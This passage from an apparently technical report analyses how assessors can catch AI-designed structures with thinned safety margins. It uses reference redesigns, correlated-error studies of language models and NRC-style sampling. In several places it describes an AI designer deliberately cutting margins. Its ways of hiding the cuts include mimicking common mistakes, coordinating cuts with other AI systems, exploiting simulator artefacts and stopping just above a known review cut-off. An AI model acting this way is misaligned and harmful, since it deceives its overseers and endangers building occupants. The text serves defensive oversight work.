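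The averages don't show how differently voting affects individual and common faults. The worst program alone accounts for 218 of the 387 average failures, and the other two programs in its group outvote it on nearly all of them. The remaining published figures are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 inputs. Any group with at least two of those 18 would fail on all 419. Such groups make up 31 percent of the total, which gives the reported average of about 131 failures. On those inputs, a single program is wrong 37.5 percent of the time and a majority vote is wrong 31 percent of the time, so voting barely reduces failures from the common fault.

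### How much voting helps on 224 problems

Ron and colleagues used a single specification and one program from each combination of agent, model and language, so one awkward piece of geometry could dominate their results. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. For every problem, each model wrote five programs for each combination of five languages and three prompt styles. The team chose problems of moderate difficulty and kept only programs that passed three basic tests.

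A program counted as reliable on a problem if it passed every test. Average reliability was 0.88 for one program, 0.90 for a vote of three and 0.91 for a vote of five. Nogueira and colleagues then calculated how much voting would have improved reliability if each program had kept its own failure rate but failed independently of the others. The actual improvement was 43% of that with three programs and 44% with five.

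The choice of models mattered most. When all the programs in a group came from one model, the share of the possible gain fell to 0.27 with three programs and 0.24 with five. Using different languages helped a little, and changing the prompt made almost no difference. So for a reference redesign, asking the submitting system to design a component again under different instructions would probably be a poor substitute for using a different system.

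Adding a second model, even a well-chosen one, may not improve on the reliability of the best single model. GPT-OSS alone had a reliability of 0.98, but the most reliable combination of two models, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97 under voting. This matters less when an assessor compares designs, because the assessor can investigate a disagreement instead of letting the weaker system outvote the stronger.

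Programs shared more failures on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. Nogueira and colleagues scored each pair of programs by how far their shared failures exceeded the number expected by chance. The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. But this score also increases with the number of tests, and each problem had ten ordinary tests and about 21 edge cases. The averages correspond to correlation coefficients of roughly 0.68 and 0.77, a much smaller increase. If engineering design behaves similarly, agreement between designs will be somewhat less reassuring for unusual loads and awkward connections than for routine members.

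Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. In one problem, the task was to work out from the layout of a grid which values were connected. 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault, which was that they relied on overall quantities such as the grid's dimensions. With a shared fault like this, a voting system may never produce a correct majority. It does less harm to a comparison, because the different patterns reveal that something is wrong. The assessor still has to look for the cause in both versions, since finding a fault in one does not show that the other is correct.

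### Are stronger models more alike?

It is disputed whether AI systems will share fewer faults as they improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 on another. For questions that both models in a pair got wrong, it measured how often they chose the same wrong answer. The average was 42 percent on the first set and 60 percent on the second, compared with 13 and 33 percent for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often. After allowing for these factors, pairs of more accurate models still made more similar errors.

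Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. Two models that are each 90 percent accurate will agree on at least 81 percent of questions by chance, because they will often both be right. Goel and colleagues therefore calculate

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

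The measure is zero when two models agree only as often as expected from their accuracies, and one when they agree completely. It also uses the probability each model gives to every answer, so it can distinguish a confident error from a near tie. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. Similarity was higher in the more accurate bands.

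Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for programs. The failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models. The least similar pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 0.80, while the most similar pair of weak models scored 2.40.

| Study | Task | Measure of similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Multiple-choice questions and scoring of CVs | Same wrong answer, or correlated scoring errors | More accurate models err more alike |
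| Goel and colleagues | Multiple-choice questions | Agreement beyond what accuracy predicts | More accurate models err more alike |
| Nogueira and colleagues | Contest programs | Failing the same tests more often than chance | Stronger models overlap less with others |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because Goel and colleagues compare strong models with each other, whereas Nogueira and colleagues mostly report how a strong model compares with all the others, including weak ones. When they combined pairs of strong models, voting achieved only a moderate share of the gain possible if the models' mistakes were independent. A strong model may therefore make different mistakes from weak models but share many with other strong models.

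The tasks also differ in the kinds of error they allow. A multiple-choice question may have one tempting wrong answer, and strong models may err mainly on such questions. If the answer key is incorrect, every model that gave the right answer would also appear to make the same mistake. Programs can fail in many more ways. Weaker models often shared simple faults, such as a method too slow for large inputs. In one problem, four models produced 209 of the 254 programs with that fault, and the strongest models avoided it. The faults left in stronger models' programs may be more varied.

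In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) question how both multiple-choice studies define independence. If two models succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones, they will agree more often than their accuracies predict, for the reason Eckhardt and Lee gave. Jo and colleagues reanalysed the data with a statistical model that gives each AI model an ability and each question a difficulty, and otherwise treats the answers as independent. Much of the apparent similarity disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative. Goel and colleagues had found that difficulty made only a slight difference, but they checked this less directly, by testing whether similarity was higher on harder questions.

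However, the new analysis can also hide real similarity. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI models, the correlation between them almost vanished, because the analysis counted a question that all of them got wrong as hard. The correlation reappeared as they added models from other companies. They can't tell whether hard questions or real similarity explains the agreement across the full set of models, and they prove that a flexible enough definition of independence can explain any pattern of agreement.

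The cause of a shared mistake matters when choosing a reference designer, although it doesn't affect whether comparing two designs reveals the mistake. If two systems make the same mistakes because they were trained similarly, a differently trained system should help. If they make them because the component is hard to design, most other designers will also struggle, and the assessor would do better to look for a test result or a worked example.

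Better models could make shared faults rarer even if their errors become more alike. Suppose a submitting system's error rate falls from 10 to 4 percent of components, while the chance that a reference system repeats a given error rises from 40 to 60 percent. The proportion of components with a shared fault then falls from 4 to 2.4 percent, but the comparison would miss 60 percent of the submitting system's errors instead of 40 percent.

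### Predicting which systems will share mistakes

Developers' names are only a rough guide for an assessor choosing an AI system as a reference designer. Kim and colleagues found two models from different companies, Google and Writer, that gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, although the companies had announced no direct connection.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict shared errors from the way models write. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and compared the answers using file compression. If two texts share many patterns, a compressor can store them together in little more space than it needs for one. Tieman and Markou also compressed shuffled versions of each text to separate patterns in character order from differences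 in which characters each model uses.

They then tested whether pairs that differed more by this measure shared fewer errors on ten unrelated benchmarks. After controlling for the models' abilities and for how similar their answers were in meaning, the rank correlation was −0.216 (95 percent interval −0.309 to −0.122). It was negative on all ten benchmarks, but the interval excluded zero on only four. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors. The relationship is consistent in direction but weak, accounting for only about 5 percent of the variation in ranks. Such a test might help to reject an obviously similar system, but it could not show that two systems will make different engineering mistakes.

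Numerical estimates are closer to design work than multiple-choice answers are. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the models behave like one forecaster with some noise. That conclusion is probably too strong, because he measured each error as the difference between the forecast and an outcome of 0 or 1. Two forecasters who sensibly gave every event a 50 percent chance would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure without having made a common mistake. The three models are also much less capable than those available in late 2026.

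The most direct evidence would come from giving the candidate systems components with known correct solutions and recording which mistakes they share. This test could reveal frequent common faults, such as omitting end-zone pressures, but it could not establish that common faults are extremely rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for software that must almost never fail, no experiment can justify assuming that separate versions fail independently. Engineering samples are much smaller than those in software tests. If one component in 1,000 had a common fault, an assessor who tested 20 components would have a 98 percent chance of seeing none.

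### What an assessor can conclude from agreement

The results of Ron and colleagues give a rough idea of how often a comparison could miss a shared mistake. If 18 of 48 programs share a mistake and the submitted program is one of them, a program chosen at random from the other 47 has a 36 percent chance of sharing it. Comparing the two programs would then reveal such a mistake at most 64 percent of the time.

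Investigating every disagreement still works much better than voting. The table gives the chance that the mistake survives on an input where it matters, assuming that the programs are drawn at random from the 48 and that investigating a disagreement always reveals the mistake.

| Arrangement | Chance that the mistake survives |
|---|---|
| One program | 37.5% |
| Three programs with a majority vote | 31% |
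| Two programs, with every disagreement investigated | 14% |
| Three programs, with every disagreement investigated | 5% |

A second reference designer therefore helps more against shared faults than against honest variation, provided the assessor doesn't simply side with the majority. If one reference differs from the other two designs, it may be the only correct one.

These figures come from programs, and all the measurements of AI errors in this field concern code, question answering or similar written tasks. Physical design could have a higher or lower rate of common faults. Engineers and AI systems learn from many of the same codes and textbooks, which should make some mistakes more common. But two designers can misjudge a load by different amounts, whereas a yes-or-no result can be wrong in only one way. Suppose the correct demand on a column is 118 kN, and two designers calculate 100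 kN and 105 kN. An assessor could dismiss the 5 percent difference as honest variation, even though both figures are more than 10 percent too low.

A flaw that only one system introduces is easier to find. If an AI system thins a roof connection, either deliberately or because of a quirk in its training, an unrelated designer has no reason to thin the same one. The flaw can be even easier to detect when the two designers have similar habits. Suppose the honest spread in capacity, s, is 0.10, but the designers' choices have a correlation of 0.75 because they tend to be generous or economical with the same components. The standard deviation of D, the logarithm of the ratio of their capacities, is then 0.10 × √(2 × (1 − 0.75)), or 0.071, instead of 0.141. With one reference, the detection rate for a 15 percent cut in capacity by the submitting system alone rises from 31 to 74 percent.

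The assessor gets this benefit only if they know about the correlation and move the alarm point closer to zero. If they kept the alarm point set for independent designers, the detection rate would fall to 16 percent, because honest variation would less often push a thinned component past it. Similarity between the designers makes a cut by only one of them easier to spot, but it would also hide any mistake or cut that both make, whether from a misunderstanding or from a shared objective such as saving material.

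The reference designer also has to be unrelated to the submitting system, because a second copy of the same model, or a model trained on its outputs, might reproduce the flaw. A system could also conceal a cut in the safety margin by imitating a mistake that many designers make, such as leaving out the end-zone pressures. Even an assessor who noticed the omission would probably take it for an honest error.

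Shared faults can also affect how an AI assessor explains a difference between two designs. Kim and colleagues had models mark other models' answers, and found that the markers gave too much credit to models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen model judged 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67 percent of those from a Llama model that had scored ten percentage points higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions. An AI assessor related to the submitting system might accept a poor reason for a low safety margin, even when an independent reference designer had exposed the low margin.

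## What happens if all the designers trim margins in the same way?

Two designers can also leave the same component with a thin margin without either making a mistake. Suppose a client asks for the lightest frame that meets the code. One column has a demand of 100 kN, and both the submitting system and the reference team give it a capacity of 102 kN. Both calculations are correct, and both margins are 0.02. If both designers had forgotten a load, an assessor could use the code or a test result to prove them wrong, but here there is no error to prove. This is shared trimming, the tendency of designers to cut margins in the same places. When it happens, the reference margin no longer shows how much reserve sound practice would leave.

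AI designers could all trim margins in the same way because they pursue the same objective, rely on the same simulator, or learned the same idea of a good design in training. Nobody seems to have measured this directly. Recent work on AI design offers some evidence about the first two causes and very little about the third.

### Pursuing the same objective

A designer whose only goal is to minimise weight or cost while meeting the design code will push each component towards a utilisation ratio of 1.0, as far as the available sizes allow. Two designers with this goal will tend to leave the same small margins, even if they have nothing else in common.

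The closed design loop that Luo and colleagues built lowered the smallest safety factor in each design, averaged over the 44 cases, from about 10.4 to 6.7, while far more designs met the code. A factor of 6.7 is still generous, so the loop probably removed waste, but an average can't show how close the thinnest members came to their limits. The scoring system also rewards designs whose utilisation falls within a preferred band, which would steer any language model in the loop towards similar reserves. When the team replaced DeepSeek V4 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average quality score barely changed (72.9 and 71.5). However, that test covered only five cases, and designs with similar scores can still have different margins.

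*AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (Starostina, Hermann and colleagues, 2026) shows in more detail how an AI designer uses up reserve. GPT-6 Astra redesigned a magnesium stent, a tubular scaffold that holds a narrowed blood vessel open. The goal was to reduce the strain in the stent's bends, where damage begins, without using more metal or leaving a narrower opening than the original. After 14 attempts, the model had reduced the strain measure by 32 percent. The best design used all but 0.3 percent of the permitted metal, and its opening was 0.003 mm above the minimum of 21.249 mm. Rebuilding and remeshing a design typically changes the opening by about 0.005 mm, so the remaining reserve in the opening was smaller than the noise in the calculation.

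The model could stop so close to the limit because it had become good at predicting the opening. Its predictions were off by 0.03 to 0.045 mm in the first round and by no more than 0.005 mm from the fourth round on. More capable designers may therefore leave less accidental reserve, although one stent is little evidence for a general rule.

On a smaller problem, a single bend described by four dimensions, different language models produced much the same design. The best designs by GPT-6 Astra, Kimi K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Mistral Large 4 were all wider at the bend and thinner along the strut. Most of the best designs were right at the limit for the opening and used its tolerance of 0.001 mm. Mistral's best design reduced the strain by 22.3 percent, but with the limits enforced exactly, no design from that session improved on the original. Bayesian optimisation, a statistical search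 that uses no engineering knowledge, found the same kind of shape in only one of five runs.

There may be one best shape, which good designers find and poor ones miss. Either way, the close agreement between these four models would not confirm that the reserve was adequate.

### Relying on the same simulator

Optimisation can magnify a shared simulator's errors, because the search tends to select designs that the simulator overrates. The resulting components have smaller safety margins than the simulator calculates, and recalculating with a different tool can reveal the difference.

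Starostina and colleagues measured this on a flat plate with a hole, an example supplied with the commercial shape optimiser Tosca. The example uses a coarse mesh, which understated the peak stress around the original round hole by about 5 percent compared with a finer mesh. After Tosca reshaped the hole, the coarse mesh understated the stress by 13 percent, because the new shape had a sharp step that the mesh could not resolve. If that stress governed a component's capacity, a reported margin of 0.20 would correspond to a true margin of about 0.05.

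AI agents worked with the same coarse mesh, which understated the stress in their designs by 4 to 10 percent. The error was not much worse than for the round hole, perhaps because the agents could add only smooth bumps to the edge. Still, an assessor who used that mesh for the comparison would not have noticed that it made every design look better than it was.

Tosca's objective on the stent was to reduce the peak stress on the surfaces it could move, and it reduced that stress by 39 percent. But strain built up in neighbouring patches that it couldn't move, and in one place reached 2.7 times the highest value covered by the material data. The simulation held stress constant beyond that value, so even a stress target that included those patches could not have reflected the extra strain.

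GPT-6 Astra exploited a different artefact, in which the simulation's artificial supports strained a bend in the stent. When the team gave it the stent's numbers without saying what they described, it moved a connecting link away from that bend, which did not improve the stent itself. A second designer with the same set-up could exploit the same artefact, but the study did not test whether designers tend to find the same one.

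### The optimizer's curse

Even if a simulator's errors average zero, its score for the selected design will tend to be too high, because a designer who keeps the highest-scoring of many candidates is likely to keep one whose error was favourable. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, and Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The selected design's score is at least as high as that of the truly best candidate, and its true value is no higher. Its score therefore overstates its true value by at least as much as the best candidate's score does, and the best candidate's overstatement averages zero if the scores are unbiased.

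If the candidates are equally strong and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the winner's score is overstated by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three candidates, 1.54 with ten and about 2.5 with 100. If the standard deviation is 5 percent, the average overstatements are about 4, 8 and 12.5 percent. Suppose 100 versions of a component all have a true capacity of 107 kN against a demand of 100 kN. On average, the winner will appear to have a capacity of about 120 kN, so its reported margin will be 0.20 when its true margin is 0.07.

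A search for the lightest component that passes has the same weakness. A candidate with a true capacity of 95 kN should fail, but with a 5 percent error it has about a 15 percent chance of passing. If a designer tries 20 such candidates, the chance that at least one will pass is 96 percent.

The overstatement is smaller if some candidates really are stronger than others. Smith and Winkler's correction to the paper (2007) replaces the original figures for that case but keeps this conclusion. The overstatement is also smaller if the candidates' errors are correlated, because an error that raises every score equally favours none of them. Small variations on one design probably share much of their error. If the correlation between errors were 0.75, the overstatement for 100 candidates would fall from 12.5 to about 6 percent.

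Starostina and colleagues saw a mild version of the curse when they rebuilt four designs with struts a thousandth of a millimetre thinner, a change too small to matter. All four scored worse, by 0.0008 to 0.0031; the original stent scored 0.16. The team attributes this to having picked the best of several noisy results. The effect was small because the noise from rebuilding was only about 1 percent. This test would not reveal errors in the material data or the loading.

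The curse can affect both the submitted design and the reference redesign, even if the designers use different simulators. If each designer reports 120 kN for a component whose true capacity is 107 kN, the reported margins match. The cross-evaluation table, however, would show each method giving its own designer's component a capacity about 12 percent higher than the other one's. The reference simulator's errors did not affect the choice of the submitted component, so on average it gives that component's true capacity. But if the two simulators' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the reference simulator will still overstate that capacity by about 6 percent.

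### Learning the same idea of a good design

The evidence for this third route is mostly indirect. Tieman and Markou found that 38 language models gave answers with similar meanings to open-ended prompts. On a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means unrelated, the average distance between two models ranged from 0.16 to 0.39. The prompts were general writing tasks, so the result doesn't show how much safety margin the models would leave in a beam.

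In the stent study, GPT-6 Astra's first idea seems to have come from what it already knew. Given the original design's results, it proposed struts that stay the same width through the bends. It made the same basic change when the team repeated the request, and a weaker version when the team withheld the results for individual bends. This suggests that two runs of one model share a starting point. No other model worked on the full stent, so we don't know whether models from different companies would share it.

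Shared feedback could have the same effect. Goel and colleagues describe a growing practice of using language models to label training data and score other models' outputs. If several developers trained design systems on scores from models that rate slender, efficient-looking structures highly, those systems might all learn to leave little safety margin. This is an inference, and nobody appears to have tested it for engineering design.

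### Sensitivity to imperfections

Structural engineers have known for decades that a structure optimised on paper can be unusually sensitive to small imperfections. A square steel tube in compression, for example, can buckle by bowing along its whole length, or its thin walls can buckle locally. For a fixed amount of steel per metre, a wider tube has thinner walls, so it resists bowing better but its walls buckle at a lower load. The strongest tube on paper is therefore one that would buckle in both ways at the same load.

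A real tube is never perfectly straight. A slight bow puts extra compression on one side, the wall there begins to buckle early, and the resulting loss of stiffness makes the bow worse. The two kinds of buckling interact more when the loads that cause them are closer together. In the classic theory, many such structures lose capacity in proportion to the two-thirds power of the imperfection's size, as long as the imperfection is small. An imperfection one eighth as large still causes a quarter of the loss, so making the tube more carefully reduces the loss by less than it reduces the imperfection.

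Design codes allow for imperfections in ordinary columns, so the danger is greater for unusual shapes that a designer checks by simulating perfect geometry. The stent model, for example, leaves out manufacturing tolerances. Two optimisers could both choose the tube with equal buckling loads and report a margin of 0.20, but both real tubes would fall short of it. The assessor can reduce this risk by specifying a set of imperfections and evaluating both designs with them. Asking how far apart each design's buckling loads are would also help, because a margin calculated for perfect geometry does not show this.

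### What shared trimming does to the comparison

The statistical test compares the submitted and reference capacities, so it can't detect a cut that both designers make. If each capacity is 15 percent below what a careful engineer would provide, the expected value of D (the logarithm of the ratio of the two capacities) is zero. The assessor will flag only the 5 percent of components expected as false alarms. Redesigning all 400 components instead of 20 would not reveal the cut, and neither would hiring more reference teams that make the same cut.

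Partial trimming of the reference weakens the check nearly as much. If the submitted component has lost 15 percent of its capacity and the reference has lost 10 percent, the submission still has 94 percent of the reference capacity (0.85 / 0.90). The expected shortfall in D falls from 0.163 to 0.057. The table gives the detection rate with one reference and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

| Cut in the reference's capacity | Detection rate at s = 0.03 | At s = 0.05 | At s = 0.10 |
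|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 74% | 31% |
| 5% | 84% | 47% | 20% |
| 10% | 38% | 20% | 11% |
| 15% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Extra references recover only part of the loss. With a 10 percent cut in every reference and s = 0.03, three references raise the detection rate from 38 to 50 percent, and an unlimited number would raise it to 60 percent. Pooling components also becomes less effective. With the same references and s = 0.10, averaging 20 independent components would reveal a 15 percent cut throughout the submission only 56 percent of the time, instead of more than 99 percent.

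The assessor may not notice the problem. Reference designs that share a habit will be very similar, and an assessor who uses that similarity to estimate how much honest designs vary will conclude that the test is very sensitive. AI designers might also deliberately coordinate to thin the same components, which would hide the cuts just as well.

### Giving the reference designers a different objective

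Minimising weight is one cause of shared trimming, so the assessor can fix the amount of material and ask the reference designers to make the smallest margin as large as possible. If steel use is proportional to capacity, spreading the example structure's steel evenly would give all 400 components a capacity of about 119.6 kN. The ten thinned components would then stand out, and restoring their reserve would reduce the capacity of each of the others by only 0.4 percent.

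This comparison works only because the cuts are local. If the submitting system had reduced all 400 components to 102 kN, reference designers using the same total amount of steel would also reach 102 kN per component, and the comparison would show no difference. If the assessor fixed the amount of steel for each component separately, the comparison would miss even local cuts, because the steel in a thinned column is only enough for another thinned column. To detect cuts throughout the structure, the assessor would need to base the total amount of steel on something other than the submitted design, such as the typical amount in similar buildings.

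Designers who maximise one kind of reserve may use up another. The stent project was in effect a test of this objective, because GPT-6 Astra had to reduce strain without adding metal. Starostina and colleagues had one of its earlier designs checked in a more detailed model that included crimping, in which the stent is squeezed onto a balloon before use. The most damaged spot had 63 percent less damage than in the original stent. However, the new design needed about 16 percent more force to crimp, and some neighbouring bends touched when the stent was fully crimped. The objective did not cover crimping, so a brief for reference designers should list every load and stage for which they must leave reserve.

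Maximising the calculated capacity also exposes the designer to the optimizer's curse. Ben-Haim describes an alternative, choosing the candidate that could tolerate the largest error and still meet the requirement. For one component, the designer divides the estimated surplus capacity by the uncertainty in the estimate. With a demand of 100 kN, a candidate with an estimated capacity of 120 kN and an uncertainty of 10 kN scores 2. A better understood candidate with 112 kN and an uncertainty of 3 kN scores 4, so it is the better choice. The method depends on honest estimates of the uncertainty, which may be hard to get for an unusual component.

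### Using a different evaluation tool

When designers have exploited a weakness in their simulator, the natural remedy is to check their designs with a different tool. The finer mesh exposed the overrated plate designs, and the more detailed stent model predicted an improvement of 14 percent, compared with 25 percent in the model used for the design. The more detailed model also included crimping and used a different alloy, so the difference between the two figures does not measure how much the first model overstated the improvement.

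The second tool works best if the designers can't anticipate it. In the plate study, the agents knew how the team would judge their designs, and one explicitly corrected for the finer mesh. That was harmless and even helpful, but a designer with enough access to the second tool could optimise against its weaknesses too. Even separate tools may rely on the same material data or buckling theory. A second tool also doesn't help against trimming that comes from the objective, because the reported margins are then correct.

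### A small set of human redesigns

The assessor can compare the AI references with a small set of redesigns by human engineers, called an anchor. Suppose that AI references leave 15 percent less capacity than a typical engineer would, that s is 0.10, and that half of its variance comes from designers' general habits. If one engineer redesigns ten components, the assessor has only about a 67 percent chance of detecting the shortfall, because that engineer may also leave unusually little capacity. If ten engineers redesign one component each, the chance rises to about 99 percent.

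If the anchor shows that the AI references are about 10 percent too low, the assessor can raise every reference capacity to match. With ten engineers and s = 0.03, this would bring the detection rate in the table back up from 38 to about 98 percent. But the correction is accurate only if the AI designers trim every component by a similar amount. If they trim roof connections heavily and columns hardly at all, an average over ten components would be wrong for both. The anchor should therefore include several components of each important type.

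Human designers are also prone to trimming margins in the same way, because they work to the same codes, often use the same software, and have clients who want cheap buildings. An engineer who relies on an AI assistant to choose sizes would bring the AI's tendencies into the anchor, so the brief should forbid using one for that purpose.

### Records from before AI design, and physical tests

Comparing a design's margins with those in older projects can show whether practice has shifted, even if every AI system trims in the same way, and nobody has to redesign a component. For example, if most beams in an AI-produced building had a utilisation ratio of 0.95, they would exceed the usual ceiling of about 0.8 in the steel frames that Dunant and colleagues examined.

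Old margins include waste as well as useful reserve, and codes, steels and analysis methods have changed since. To make a fair comparison, the assessor needs the code edition, component type and governing load as well as the margin ratios. Such records are limited, and as more engineers use AI tools, we will learn less from new projects about how people designed without them. It would therefore be sensible for firms to preserve the old calculations now.

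The records may also matter for the codes, because experience can help justify a minimum margin, as it did for the aircraft factor of 1.5. If past structures usually had more reserve than their codes required, their good performance is weaker evidence that the minimum alone is enough. Designers who all trim to a utilisation ratio of 1.0 would rely on the minimum more heavily than their predecessors did.

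Physical tests avoid simulator errors and include real imperfections. If the optimizer's curse has inflated a reported capacity by 12.5 percent, and the strength of nominally identical specimens varies by 5 percent, breaking three specimens would reveal the overstatement about 99 percent of the time. Testing is practical for a bracket or a connection, but rarely for a whole roof, and the specimens must be made the same way as the real components.

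Even testing a thinned component to failure would probably only confirm the 102 kN that the designer reported. The assessor would still need the anchor or the old records to judge whether its strength should have been 120 kN.

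## Which components should be redesigned?

A reference redesign can reveal a thinned safety margin only in the components the assessor redesigns. Redesigning all 400 components of the example structure would mean designing it twice, so the assessor normally redesigns only a sample. The best way to choose the sample depends on whether margins were thinned as a by-product of the design process or by a system that tries to guess which components the assessor will check.

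### Simple random sampling

The simplest method gives every component the same chance of selection. If a structure has N components, of which K are thinned, and the assessor draws n of them, the chance of drawing at least one thinned component is

1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance of missing all K. It comes from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws in which nothing is put back.

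If ten of 400 components are thinned, the assessor has to draw 103 for a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the ten. The required number falls to 55 if 20 components are thinned, and rises to 180 if five are and 380 if only one is.

The comparison can miss a thinned component even when the sample includes it. With honest variation of s = 0.10 and one reference, the detection rate is 31 percent. The 103 redesigns include 2.6 thinned components on average, of which the comparison flags 0.8. The chance of flagging at least one is just over 56 percent, and the assessor also has to deal with about five flags on sound components. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take about 334 redesigns. A tighter brief would help more than a larger sample, because reducing s to 0.05 would raise the chance to 88 percent with the original 103 redesigns.

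A random sample also lets the assessor draw conclusions about the components outside it. Suppose the assessor redesigns 60 components chosen at random and finds nothing wrong. If a redesign always detected a thinned component, the assessor could be 95 percent confident that the structure has no more than about 18 of them. At a detection rate of 31 percent, the limit rises to about 60, which is too high to be very reassuring. But a sample chosen by judgement gives no such limit, which was the objection to the sample used at Diablo Canyon.

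### Choosing by consequence of failure

Random sampling devotes as much effort to a handrail post as to a column that holds up six floors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long chosen more selectively. In 2006, it began inspecting the design of selected components at every operating reactor once every two years. Under an early version of the procedure (71111.21), the NRC team reviewed 15 to 20 components that mattered to the plant's risk and had little design margin.

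The rules have since changed several times. Since 1 July 2026, inspectors have worked under the NRC's *Engineering Safety Performance Inspection* (2026), which replaced larger team inspections held every four years. It provides for one inspection per site every three years, typically by two or three people over two weeks. One of its example plans covers only four components or systems, plus a modification and a review of another change. The document refers inspectors to the criteria in the NRC's *Comprehensive Engineering Team Inspection (CETI)* (2025) for choosing what to inspect.

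Those criteria include three measures taken from a plant's risk model:

- Risk achievement worth is the factor by which the estimated frequency of core damage would rise if the component had failed. Inspectors give priority to values of 1.3 or more.
- Risk reduction worth is the factor by which that frequency would fall if the component always worked. The priority level is 1.005.
- The Birnbaum value is roughly the amount by which the yearly frequency would rise if the component had failed. Inspectors look for values above one in a million.

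Risk achievement worth and the Birnbaum value are better than risk reduction worth for finding thinning. Suppose a component fails once in 10,000 demands, and its failure would multiply the frequency of core damage by ten. Its risk achievement worth is 10, but its risk reduction worth is only about 1.001, because it is calculated on the assumption that the component almost never fails. Thinning undermines that assumption, so the component belongs near the top of the list.

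Few buildings have a risk model of this kind, but a structural assessor can get a rough equivalent by removing each component from the analysis in turn and recording how much of the structure would collapse. When there is money for only a few redesigns, this ranking is a good way to choose more important components, although it does not make a thinned component easier to find.

The NRC's practice is a precedent for how to choose components, but it does not show that components with reduced safety margins are found where inspectors look. NRC inspectors review documents and equipment and do not produce designs of their own.

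### Choosing by the smallest reported margin

The NRC also asks inspectors to consider low margins, and it uses "margin" broadly. Analytical margin is close to the safety margin used here, since it compares what a component has to do with what calculations or tests show it can do. Operating margin concerns the time operators have to act, and maintenance margin concerns the equipment's condition and fault history. Complexity margin is a subjective judgement of how likely a complicated design is to contain an error.

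In the example structure, sorting the components by reported margin would put all ten thinned ones at the top of the list. Sorting works less well when sound practice calls for different margins in different places. Suppose a careful engineer would give a connection with an uncertain load a capacity of 150 kN, and the submitting system cuts it by 15 percent to 127.5 kN. The reported margin is still 0.275, higher than the 0.20 of an ordinary component that was not thinned, so the connection would be at the bottom of the list.

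Sorting by reported margin also misses components whose margins are overstated. The strut whose end was falsely modeled as fixed, for example, would be listed among the sound components. NRC inspectors can sometimes catch such an error by comparing the design calculation with test results from the plant, but an unbuilt design has no test results. The assessor should therefore recalculate as many components as the budget allows and sort by the recalculated margins.

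A fixed cut-off is also easy to evade. If the submitting system knows that the assessor redesigns every component with a margin below 0.05, it can reduce the margin only to 0.06. That still removes almost 12 percent of the capacity of a 120 kN component.

### Choosing by type

In a stratified sample, the assessor divides the components into groups, called strata, such as columns, beams, foundations and connections, and draws some from each. Stratifying barely improves the odds of finding a thinned component when every group gets the same share of the draw. Suppose the 400 components fall into ten types of 40 each, and all ten thinned ones are roof connections. Drawing ten from each type gives a 96 percent chance of including at least one thinned component, compared with 95 percent for drawing 100 from the whole list.

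Stratified sampling helps more with small groups of components. If a building has eight transfer beams, which carry columns that stop above ground level, a simple random draw of 60 components has a 27 percent chance of including none of them. A stratified draw can guarantee that two or three are included. It also lets the assessor pool the results for one type of component, which makes a pattern of small cuts to safety margins easier to see.

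The Independent Design Verification Program, which checked PG&E's corrected equipment at Diablo Canyon, sampled by category and chose items it had not examined before, to cover more of the plant. For ventilation fans, it drew one at random from the larger units among the eight types still unchecked. For tanks, it reviewed a single package of the new calculations and found a wrong formula for bolt stress. It judged the error to be an isolated mistake, but one package is weak evidence for that. When an assessor finds an error in the only sample from a category, it would be sensible to draw another.

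The current NRC rule encourages inspectors to consider areas that have not had a recent review, which spreads coverage across a plant. But if an assessor never returns to a component, a designer who knows this can reduce its safety margin in the next revision without being caught. Keeping checked components in the draw, with a smaller chance of selection, would remove that opportunity.

### Widening the sample

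An assessor can also start with a small sample and enlarge it if it reveals a problem. This worked for the piping at Diablo Canyon because the same problems recurred in many places. It works less well when faults are rare. A sample of 40 components from the example structure has a 66 percent chance of including a thinned one, but at a detection rate of 31 percent, the chance of flagging one is only 27 percent. In the other 73 percent of cases, the assessor has no valid reason to enlarge the sample.

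With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the same 40 redesigns have about an 86 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm, so an assessor who widened the sample after every flag would usually widen it.

The first sample therefore has to be large enough to be useful by itself. The assessor should also decide in advance which components a wider sample would add, such as every component of the same type, because it is tempting to settle for a small extension when a project is running late.

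### A designer who anticipates the check

The analysis so far assumes that the location of thinned components is unrelated to the sampling plan. This is reasonable for an optimiser that trims wherever the next smaller steel section passes, but wrong for a system that thins components deliberately and has information about how assessors choose which ones to redesign.

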